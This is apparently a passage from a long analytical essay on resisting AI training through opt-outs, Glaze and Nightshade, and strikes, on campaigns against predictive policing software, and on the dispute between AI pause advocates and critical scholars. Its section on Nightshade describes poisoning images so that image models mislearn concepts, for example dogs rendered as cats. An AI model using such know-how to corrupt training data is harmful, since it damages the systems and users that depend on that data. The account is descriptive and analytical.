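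A do-not-train registry lists individual works instead of websites. Spawning, a start-up, launched one in 2022, and the image-model company Stability AI agreed to honour it. A registry can cover a drawing that somebody else has posted, which robots.txt on the artist's own site can't do. But the artist has to find the copies first, and developers have to check the list.

The European Union gives some of these requests legal force. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse large collections by computer, a practice called text and data mining. The permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved that use, for example by machine-readable means. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. Only the copyright owner can make a reservation, unlike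 an objection to Meta's use of personal posts.

It is still unsettled what counts as a legal reservation against AI use. Some fan fiction writers put a line at the top of a story asking people not to use it for AI. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that German law accepts only machine-readable reservations, while Slovak law doesn't require any particular form. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that ordinary language might be machine-readable, and the appeal court called the question disputed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 but had not decided the case by October. Even a robots.txt file may not be enough, since an Amsterdam court ruled that one excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient.

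### How much of the web has opted out

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived pages to follow each site's rules from 2016 to April 2024, and measured restrictions in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model learns from. A token counted as restricted if its site completely barred at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers they tracked.

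| Share of tokens under restriction | About a year earlier | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets, by robots.txt | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sources in the datasets, by robots.txt | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest sources, by robots.txt | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Terms of service, which most crawlers don't read, restricted 45% of C4. Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would fully restrict another 2 to 4 percentage points of the three datasets by April 2025.

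These are large changes for one year. Longpre and colleagues measured how much a crawler that obeyed every rule would miss if it went back. The results do not mean that developers lost a third of their best text, because C4 comes from a crawl made in April 2019 and a rule added in 2023 doesn't delete what a company already has. A crawler that obeyed the rules would lose recent news first, so its developer's data would become outdated before it ran short.

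Later studies counted websites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025. Reputable news sites refuse much more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of them blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If crawlers comply, these refusals could leave models with a worse selection of news, though the paper did not test any models for this.

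Lawenda's survey of October 2026 is the broadest and shows the lowest rates. He checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These rates are consistent with the earlier figures because one newspaper's site can hold more text than the sites of hundreds of small shops. His list also came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, which avoids that problem, 4.30% opted out.

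Many of these opt-outs come from a hosting company's default setting rather than a site owner's decision. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, bars AI training by default, and its setting accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Shoptet made the decision for thousands of shopkeepers who may not know about it. When owners have to switch on an opt-out themselves, few do. Only 0.19% of the sites that Lawenda found on Squarespace, a website builder, used its setting against AI crawlers.

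Artists use the same setting far more often. Liu and colleagues examined the websites of over 1,100 artists in 2024 and found that 17% of those hosted by Squarespace blocked AI crawlers. That share is still small, given that artists overwhelmingly want to block crawlers. Part of the reason is that 59% of the artists surveyed had never heard of robots.txt, and many use hosting companies that don't let them edit the file.

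### Whether crawlers obey

The big AI companies' training crawlers mostly obeyed a complete ban in robots.txt when researchers tested them. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, put increasingly strict robots.txt files on a busy university website for two weeks each. Under the complete ban, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested only robots.txt itself. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, kept copying pages. Liu and colleagues likewise found that Bytespider was the only major training crawler to ignore the file.

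Partial bans worked less well. When the file confined crawlers to one part of the site, only about 30% of GPTBot's requests complied. Apple's crawler obeyed in Liu and colleagues' test but hardly at all in Kim and colleagues'. Impostors could explain some differences like this, since any program can call itself Applebot. The researchers also can't identify who runs scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers, so these studies give little assurance about companies that hide what they collect.

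Taking a page down may not keep it out of a chatbot's answers. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed different details to each visiting crawler, then asked 18 chatbots about them. They used the details in each chatbot's answers to identify which crawler had supplied it. Blocking crawlers or taking a site offline largely failed to keep its content out of answers once a search engine or AI company had stored it. The experiment covered pages that chatbots look up while answering, not training, but an artist who wants to keep their work out of AI will care about both.

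Artists who block crawlers can also lose customers. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting websites charge AI programs for access, notes that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with several purposes. Blocking such a bot to keep work out of AI training can remove the artist's site from search results.

### Images that mislead a model

Opt-outs work only if the companies that want the data honor them. In *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, Agnew, McKee and colleagues argue that a tool gives people real power to resist only if it works without the consent of those who benefit from the harm. Glaze and Nightshade, free programs from the University of Chicago, meet that condition because artists run them on their own pictures before posting.

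An image generator represents each training picture as a set of numbers that describe features such as shapes and brushwork. Glaze protects an artist's style by changing a picture's pixels slightly, so that it looks nearly the same to a person but its numbers resemble those of another style. A model trained on glazed charcoal portraits might produce something like abstract painting when a user asks for that artist's work. Nightshade is meant to make copying without permission expensive for the developer, and it works by changing how a model represents a picture's subject. It can make a picture of a dog register as a cat, and if enough such pictures enter the training data, anyone who asks the model for a dog may get a cat.

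In tests the Glaze team published in 2023, artists judged that imitation failed more than 92% of the time under ordinary conditions, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to get around the protection. The team later reported that fewer than 100 Nightshade images could corrupt the output of a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, for a single prompt. The developers ran these experiments themselves, and the results do not show that Nightshade has damaged any company's released model.

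Other researchers soon defeated both tools. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues reported that simple, readily available methods could overcome Glaze and similar protections, and people who compared the resulting imitations confirmed it. In 2025 researchers said their program LightShed recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the protection. Artists are at a disadvantage because a picture's protection is fixed when they post it, and a developer who saves the picture can wait for a better way to remove the protection.

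Cloaking may still deter someone who wants a quick copy of an artist's style and won't bother to remove the cloaking. Many artists evidently think it is worth the trouble. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 71% of those who had taken any measures against AI used Glaze. However, two of the researchers had helped create Glaze, and their contacts may have included many of its users. Neither program protects text. Taylor and colleagues mention fan fiction writers who have taken their stories offline, and others who wrote sexually explicit ones to spoil the training data.

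### Strikes over AI

Screenwriters and actors could pressure their employers in a way that an illustrator working alone could not. The Writers Guild of America struck against the Hollywood studios for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118 days. Both strikes were also about pay, especially from streaming, so AI was only one reason members held out.

Under the writers' contract, AI could not be credited as a writer, and studios could not make writers use it. Studios had to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train models on existing scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not.

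The actors won a requirement that studios get a performer's consent and pay them before making a digital replica of them. Their contract still let studios create wholly synthetic performers, though in some cases studios had to notify the union and bargain with it. Video-game performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025, with AI as the main remaining dispute. They won similar consent and disclosure rules for replicas, and the right to suspend consent for new replica material during a strike.

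These clauses address the complaint about jobs better than any robots.txt file could, because an employer who breaks them faces a grievance or another strike. But they bind only the studios and game companies that signed them. OpenAI did not sign the writers' contract, and it did not need Hollywood's writers to keep working because it could train on existing text.

### Whether refusal turns into payment

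Publishers have had some success using opt-outs to bargain for payment. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. These publishers had in effect made payment a condition of access, and OpenAI regained access to their pages.

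Licensing money does not necessarily reach the people who did the work. Volunteers answer one another's technical questions on Stack Exchange's sites, but the company makes the deals. An artist who posts on a large platform is in much the same position. A licence can therefore satisfy a publisher's objection to unpaid copying without addressing the writer's objection to training.

Authors obtained a much larger sum from Anthropic by suing. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw any model. The settlement shows that pirating books can be very expensive, but it is poor evidence that refusing works,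 because under the judge's reasoning Anthropic could have bought a copy of each book and trained on it even if the author objected.

European authors may end up in a stronger position, depending on *Like Company v Google Ireland*, which Lawenda lists as still pending in October 2026. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model involves reproducing works, and whether the text-and-data-mining rule applies to training. If the court answers yes to both, authors who have validly reserved their rights would have something to license, but they would have much less if it finds no reproduction.

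### What each method changed

| Method | Data supply | Cost to companies | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Crawlers that obey lose new material, especially news, but companies keep older copies | Licence fees to some publishers | Licences for publishers, seldom for individual artists |
| Glaze and Nightshade | Pictures stay available but may mislead image models | Work to detect or clean pictures, of unknown size | None |
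| Strikes | No direct change | Lost production, then pay for digital replicas | Limits on AI in scriptwriting and on replicas of performers |

Strikes changed the most for the people who took part, and opt-outs restricted the most data. No good evidence shows that strikes, opt-outs, or tools such as Glaze and Nightshade slowed frontier training. Glaze and Nightshade target image generators and do not affect the text that language models learn from. The strikers' contracts did not bind AI developers as such.

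Opt-outs had the best chance of slowing frontier AI development, and any effect should be easiest to see at OpenAI. In April 2024, its crawlers were barred from 25.9% of the tokens in C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. OpenAI still went on releasing more capable models. It might have moved faster with unrestricted access, so this doesn't prove that opt-outs had no effect, but any delay was too small to notice from outside.

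Opt-outs may help the largest companies against smaller rivals. Longpre and colleagues warn that the restrictions will also affect academic and non-commercial AI. OpenAI can pay for a publisher's licence, but a university group that obeys robots.txt and cannot afford one loses access to the text.

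## Abolishing or reforming police technology

Unlike artists, who can keep new drawings off the web, residents cannot withhold their neighbourhood's crime records from the police. People who object to police software therefore try to make the police give it up or the city council ban it. Reformers would accept better software under stricter rules, but abolitionists, who want to end policing and prisons altogether, argue that even a fairer tool expands policing.

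### How the software predicts crime

In predictive policing, police use past records to decide where to patrol or whom to watch. Los Angeles police did both, and the Los Angeles Police Commission had its Office of the Inspector General examine the results. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes each program.

PredPol analysed ten years of records and marked small boxes on a map where crime was most likely in the next 12 hours. Officers drove to the boxes when they had no calls to answer. The software treated crime like an earthquake with aftershocks, so a burglary temporarily raised the expected number of crimes nearby.

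Operation LASER, which began in 2011, ranked people using a points system. Analysts originally gave someone five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun, and any violent crime on their record. They added one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, which staff explained as a recorded encounter connected with a gun. A man on parole with one violent crime and three such contacts would score 13. Each police area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers, and officers could then write to them, visit them or check them for warrants. Police contact that raised a person's score could therefore lead to more police contact.

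Places can get caught in the same feedback loop. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second because they used to patrol the first more. The software divides the next 100 patrols in the same proportion. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, officers add six crimes to the first district's record and four to the second's. The totals are now 66 and 44, so the first district again gets 60% of the patrols, and the new data seem to justify the split.

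*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that a small real difference in crime between areas makes the feedback loop worse. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, is more likely to choose the one with more crimes recorded so far, and learns only about the area visited. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area ends up with all the patrols, although it has only about 52% of the crime.

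Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. Under the paper's formula, if residents' reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the quieter area ends up with about 46% of patrols, close to its 48% share of crime. If discoveries get 90% of the weight, it ends up with about 38%. Ensign and colleagues also propose a data correction that removes the loop in their model.

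The feedback loop is therefore a stronger objection to predicting drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them, than to predicting car thefts, which owners report. Los Angeles used PredPol for car thefts and break-ins, so the loop there was probably fairly weak.

### The case for rules and audits

Police officers chose where to patrol and whom to watch long before they had software, and outsiders can't audit choices based on hunches. Reformers argue that a written formula at least lets an outsider check who is on a list and why.

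The Los Angeles review supports them. Inspectors visited eight police areas and found that two didn't use LASER's points, five had added people on officers' informal suggestions, and three had listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. The police department proposed dropping the points for gangs and police contacts, telling people they were on the list, and letting them appeal. Dropping the contact points would have ended the feedback loop in the scores, and appeals would have given people a way off the list.

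Reformers also want accuracy standards, particularly for facial recognition. Inquest, a magazine about ending mass incarceration, recounts how Detroit police arrested a woman named Woodruff in front of her children after the software matched her to footage from a petrol station. Prosecutors dropped the charges a month later. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit over an earlier mistaken arrest and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone.

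Under a typical surveillance ordinance, police who want to buy a tool must first publish what it does and how they will use it, hold a public hearing and get the council's approval. They must then report on the tool every year. New York City's POST Act of 2020 is weaker because it requires police to publish policies but gives the council no vote on each tool.

*Abolition by Algorithm*, a law review article, defends prediction as a way to shrink policing. Courts could release the prisoners whom an algorithm rates least likely to reoffend, stopping when further releases would increase crime. The article estimates that similar methods could eliminate at least 40% of street stops without increasing crime. In its hypothetical example, a country that is 12% Black has a million prisoners, 33% of them Black. Using an algorithm cuts the total to 100,000, of whom 40% are Black. The Black share of prisoners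 rises, but the number of Black prisoners above their share of the population falls from 210,000 to 28,000.

This is a good argument against judging a tool only by its racial proportions. However, the article acknowledges that no jurisdiction has achieved reductions on this scale, and attributes this to the policies that jurisdictions chose. A police department, not the algorithm, decides whether to use the same predictions to stop fewer people or to stop different people.

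### Why abolitionists reject a fairer tool

Abolitionists expect police departments to use software to expand. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in the Skid Row district of Los Angeles, campaigned against both LASER and PredPol. Its *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* recounts that in April 2020, the month the department's use of PredPol ended, the department announced a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. PredPol's maker renamed the product Geolitica and began marketing it as a tool for police accountability. In the Coalition's view, critics' demand for accountability had become a reason to collect more data.

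It makes the same complaint about surveillance ordinances. Los Angeles police invited Brian Hofer, who runs a nonprofit that promotes such laws, to present his model ordinance. According to emails the Coalition obtained, he had told them privately that under his model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected". Two months later, the department included his proposals in a request for $213 million in extra funding. The emails suggest police had little to fear from a vote, although councils may have required changes to some plans before approving them. The Coalition doesn't say how much of the $213 million was for Hofer's proposals.

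The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Data-Driven Policing* argues that decades of civilian oversight and transparency laws have not reduced police power. The coalition still attends the police commission's meetings, but to protest and to watch the department's leaders.

Barabas (2022), in *Refusal in Data Ethics*, argues that engineers should stop optimising systems that punish people, even when the project promises to reduce bias. Her research team once considered measuring how well electronic monitoring worked for defendants awaiting trial. An organiser warned them that court data left out much of what mattered. A well-known study of monitoring had used 122 variables, but none for employment or housing. The team dropped the idea because a favourable result could have hidden the harm that monitoring did. Barabas also cites a Harvard researcher's complaint that officials demand far more evidence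 to shrink the system than to expand it.

Sarah Hamid applies the argument to tools meant to protect people. In *Towards Collective Safety* (2022), she and Rachel Kuo argue that technology for monitoring online abuse expands the state's capacity for violence and makes police methods seem legitimate. Hamid also works on archives, training and urgent research for groups campaigning against police technology. Her position is harder to defend to someone who is receiving threats and wants the police to trace them, unless the campaigners can offer another form of protection.

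### The test for an abolitionist step

Since few abolitionists expect policing to end at once, they need a way to choose among smaller changes. Critical Resistance (2022), an American group that works to abolish prisons and policing, asks four questions of any proposal:

- Does it reduce funding to police?
- Does it challenge the idea that police increase safety?
- Does it reduce the tools, tactics and technology police have?
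- Does it reduce the scale of policing?

Body cameras fail all four tests, while cutting the size of the police force passes. The cameras cost money, give police another means of surveillance, and support the idea that policing is safe when officers do it properly.

An audited version of PredPol would fail too, because the police would keep the tool and gain a certificate of fairness. The actual end of PredPol is harder to judge. It removed a tool and avoided a future bill, but it cut little existing spending because the department was getting the software free in 2019. It also did nothing to challenge the police's legitimacy. BuzzFeed News reported that the chief blamed the financial effects of the pandemic and denied that activists' concerns were the reason. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him calling PredPol "a strategy we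 used" and describing the choice to end it as a hard decision.

*Reforming Abolition*, another law review article, objects that such tests replace one vague word with another and reject changes that would help people now. The right to appeal a LASER listing, for example, would have failed the test, but someone whom officers kept visiting at home would have wanted it. The four questions help predict whether a change will strengthen the police, but they don't cover what it would do for people already on a list. Campaigners could support a right to appeal as a temporary protection while demanding an end to the list. *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform* allows for this, since it describes movements that pursue reforms with abolition as their long-term aim.

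### What cities decided

| City | Decision | Exceptions and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Police ended LASER in April 2019 and PredPol in April 2020 | The department adopted a new data framework |
| San Francisco | Supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019 to bar city departments from using facial recognition | The ban did not cover businesses or federal agencies. In March 2024 voters let police try new surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting a policy |
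| Santa Cruz | The council banned predictive policing and facial recognition in June 2020 | The council can approve a tool if it finds that the tool protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias |
| Pittsburgh | The mayor announced in June 2020 that the city had stopped its pilot of crime "hot spot" predictions | In September 2020 the council made any future use subject to its approval |
| New Orleans | The council banned facial recognition and predictive policing in December 2020 | In July 2022 it voted 4–2 to allow facial recognition for investigating violent crimes, but kept the ban on predictive policing |

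Protest contributed to the end of LASER, a data-driven policing program in Los Angeles. The LAPD ended it the day after members of the civilian commission questioned whether such strategies worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues studied Pittsburgh's pilot, among other abandoned systems, in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024).

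Some of the bans required little change from the police. Santa Cruz had been one of PredPol's first customers, but its police chief had suspended the software in 2017, three years before the council banned it. The police in New Orleans lost more under their city's ban, and the council reversed part of it when homicides were rising and the mayor wanted the technology back.

More recent disputes concern licence-plate readers, cameras that record passing cars and check their plates against lists of wanted vehicles. Flock Safety, a large supplier, lets police forces search one another's cameras, so a city that buys the cameras may also help distant agencies, including immigration authorities. Austin let its trial lapse in June 2025. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract that August after state officials found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data, and Santa Cruz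 ended its contract in January 2026. In December 2025, however, Oakland approved a contract worth about $2 million.

In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension with Flock. In October the mayor extended the arrangement for five months at no charge, which did not require the council's approval. A rule that depends on spending doesn't cover free trials, and PredPol had also been free in Los Angeles.

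Cities have also split over gunshot detectors, networks of microphones that alert police to sounds like gunfire. Organisers opposed to Chicago's system, ShotSpotter, argued in Inquest that a company selling such technology could not make communities safer. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, but that December New York renewed its own contract for three years at a cost of about $22 million.

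### The European Union's partial ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some police uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The Act also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras.

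The EU AI Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such uses, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each one in advance. Police can still run facial recognition on recorded footage, subject to other rules in the Act.

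These prohibitions would probably not have covered either Los Angeles program. PredPol made predictions about places, not people. LASER did rank people, but largely on arrests and parole status, and a commander approved each list. It also calculated scores by simply adding points, which may not count as AI. By Critical Resistance's test, the Act takes away some tools while giving others a legal procedure that makes them look more legitimate.

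### What the evidence shows about crime and stops

The best-known evidence for PredPol comes from a trial in three areas of Los Angeles. Crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places selected by the software as in those selected by police analysts. Patrols in the software's locations reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice as much as patrols in the analysts' locations. Courthouse News reports that graduate students urged the police commission to reject this research because its author, Jeff Brantingham, had co-created PredPol. His interest in the company is a reason to want an independent trial, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

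A second study of the same trial compared the software with the analysts' usual methods and found no significant difference in the proportion of minority residents among those arrested. Both methods could still have been sending police disproportionately to the same communities.

Results elsewhere vary. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant fall in property crime. In Pittsburgh, Dylan Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that serious violent crime was 25% lower in the hot spots that received extra patrols, with no sign that the patrols led to excessive arrests. This complicates the case for abolition, because the city dropped a program that may have protected people. But the experiment tested the patrols and the predictions together, and police might have achieved much of the benefit by patrolling places already known to be dangerous.

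The evidence for ranking people is weaker. RAND researchers studied an early version of Chicago's list of people at risk of being involved in shootings and found that those on it were no less likely to be shot than similar people, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. LASER's research partner credited it with a 56% drop in homicides in one area, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but homicides in a single area can vary a lot from year to year. The Office of the Inspector General found that violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER's zones and 4% outside them between 2017 and 2018. Up to a third of the patrol time recorded in the zones came from police cars parked at stations.

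Chicago's inspector general found that only 9.1% of gunshot-detector alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 led police to evidence of a gun crime. The other alerts were not necessarily false, because a shooter can leave before police arrive. Eric Piza and colleagues found that police in Kansas City collected more ballistic evidence with detectors, but that the number of people shot did not fall.

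Nobody has good figures on whether these tools cause wrongful stops. Officers rarely record that a prediction led them to stop someone, and the Los Angeles review could not connect most of the arrests of people on LASER's lists to the program. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers cited frequent gunshot alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. It is therefore plausible that alerts make everyone nearby look more suspicious, but the finding doesn't show how many stops the alerts caused.

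The effects of removing a tool are no easier to evaluate. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol just as the pandemic emptied the streets, so comparing crime before and after reveals almost nothing about the software. Homicides fell in Chicago in the year after the city switched off its gunshot detectors, but they also fell in many cities that kept theirs.

### When police get around a ban

Critics of bans warn, with good evidence, that police will turn to tools that are harder for the public to see. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked other police agencies to run facial recognition searches for them, despite the city's ban. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had received live facial recognition alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for two years. The city's 2022 amendment had allowed searches in particular investigations of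 violent crime, not continuous scanning of the street. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, while the newspaper was investigating.

Abolitionists can reply that police have also kept technology secret where no ban existed. New Orleans had no ban when its police used Palantir's prediction software, starting in 2012, without the knowledge of key council members until journalists exposed it in 2018. Abolitionists also see evasion of bans as a reason to cut police budgets and data collection, because a department with less money and fewer records has fewer resources for replacing a banned tool.

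The reply is right about where secrecy comes from, but a smaller budget would not have stopped New Orleans police from accepting free alerts from a private camera network. To prevent that, a ban has to cover searches that outsiders run for the police, and it has to let residents sue when officers break it. Requiring police to log every request and letting an auditor read the log would also help. An abolitionist ban would then depend on the kind of oversight that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition distrusts.

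## Critical scholars and AI pause advocates on each other's calls to stop

Campaigners against police software wanted city councils to ban it. People who want to halt frontier AI ask much the same of national governments, but they mostly come from a separate movement, AI safety, whose members mainly fear that developers will lose control of very capable systems. Several well-known critical scholars reject that movement's reasons and did not back its first big call to stop.

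### Why stopping seemed possible

Pause advocates first had to persuade other people who feared extinction from AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that this group had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task) but had hardly considered trying to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. By "slowing down" she meant reducing AI research overall, shifting people and money towards safer research, or halting particular kinds of work until researchers are confident that they are safe.

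Grace mainly argues that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on their own experiments. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement.

She also thought people exaggerate how much formal coordination a halt would need. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain from it. Developers would have as little reason to build a superintelligence if they believed it would probably kill them too.

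These examples show that restraint is common but not that it is wise, and the vaccine ban may have led to many deaths. The comparison with sand also depends on developers agreeing about the danger. Grace acknowledged that they might be firmly committed to a mistaken view of it, or might gain personally before the harm occurred. She held no strong view on any particular measure and argued mainly that slowing down deserved serious thought.

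### The 2023 letter and the reply to it

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, brought the idea to the public with an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which now has more than 31,000 signatories, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

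During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories feared that machines would flood the public with propaganda, take people's jobs and eventually outnumber and replace humans. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once there was good reason to be confident that their effects would be positive. That puts the burden of proof on developers, and Wang and colleagues would do the same for software that predicts people's futures. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that the pause would not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

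The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. All four objected to the letter's use of their work. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March.

They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks and records of origin to help people recognise synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions, but added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not either.

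They objected to the reasons given. They thought the talk of "powerful digital minds" came from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. In their view, such language exaggerates what the software can do, encourages people to trust ChatGPT uncritically, and makes the machine seem responsible for what its builders did.

The four said three harms were already happening. Companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale to make products that enriched a few firms. Synthetic media was spreading, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information. Power was also becoming more concentrated, which made inequality worse.

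Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists, immigrants facing automated border controls, and workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs. They did not endorse the moratorium, but they denied that the race to build larger models was inevitable and called it a series of decisions driven by profit.

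The letter addressed some present harms, despite the complaint that it addressed none. Its signatories mentioned propaganda and asked for liability for damage caused by AI. But they said nothing about how companies obtained their data or treated the people who filter outputs. They also left the protocols to labs and experts. The Manifest-No refuses to let the privileged decide for others, which would count against this arrangement.

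A critic could have supported a pause for different reasons, because stopping the next training run would also have stopped some data collection. But the reasons determine what officials will inspect. A regulator worried about future minds will track large clusters of chips, while one worried about exploitation will look at employment contracts and the sources of training data.

### What later statements asked for

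The 2023 letter did not slow the industry, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, with more than 71,000 signatures, made a different demand. It called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

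This is what Pierce called foreclosure, since it would stop a technology before it exists. It would still allow the training of some models more capable than today's. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told reporters that it was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, another signatory, argued that people who think superintelligence is far off have little to fear from the rule, because on their own view it would hardly affect anything for years.

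Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that enforcing the prohibition would require a global body with dangerous powers. He also could not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are much easier to implement.

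Tegmark's reply is enough to defend signing a statement of principle, but a regulator could not use it to decide which training run to stop, and developers may not know beforehand whether a run will produce a superintelligence. The second condition comes closer to the critics' demand for a say than anything in the 2023 letter, although a majority could approve a system that harms a minority.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers published the third text, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of progress.

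The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the employees did not ask for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says they asked for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the text. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an estimate, based on signature counts and LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent to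 have no plan for one.

Some pause advocates found the letter too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, objected to the letter's opening remark that AI could greatly improve the future but was not guaranteed to. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

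### Whether the warnings are a distraction

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the criticism of longtermism in a 2024 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities. They traced the ambition to build AGI to ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and urged researchers to build bounded systems instead. That history may explain why some founders and donors care so much about AGI, but someone who rejects all those ideologies could still fear a system that its engineers can't control.

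Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticised the reasoning more directly. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the social effects of algorithms, they said they took long-term risks seriously but objected to calculations that multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future people. A 1% risk to a trillion future lives, for example, counts as 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people alive today, so no violation of living people's rights could outweigh it.

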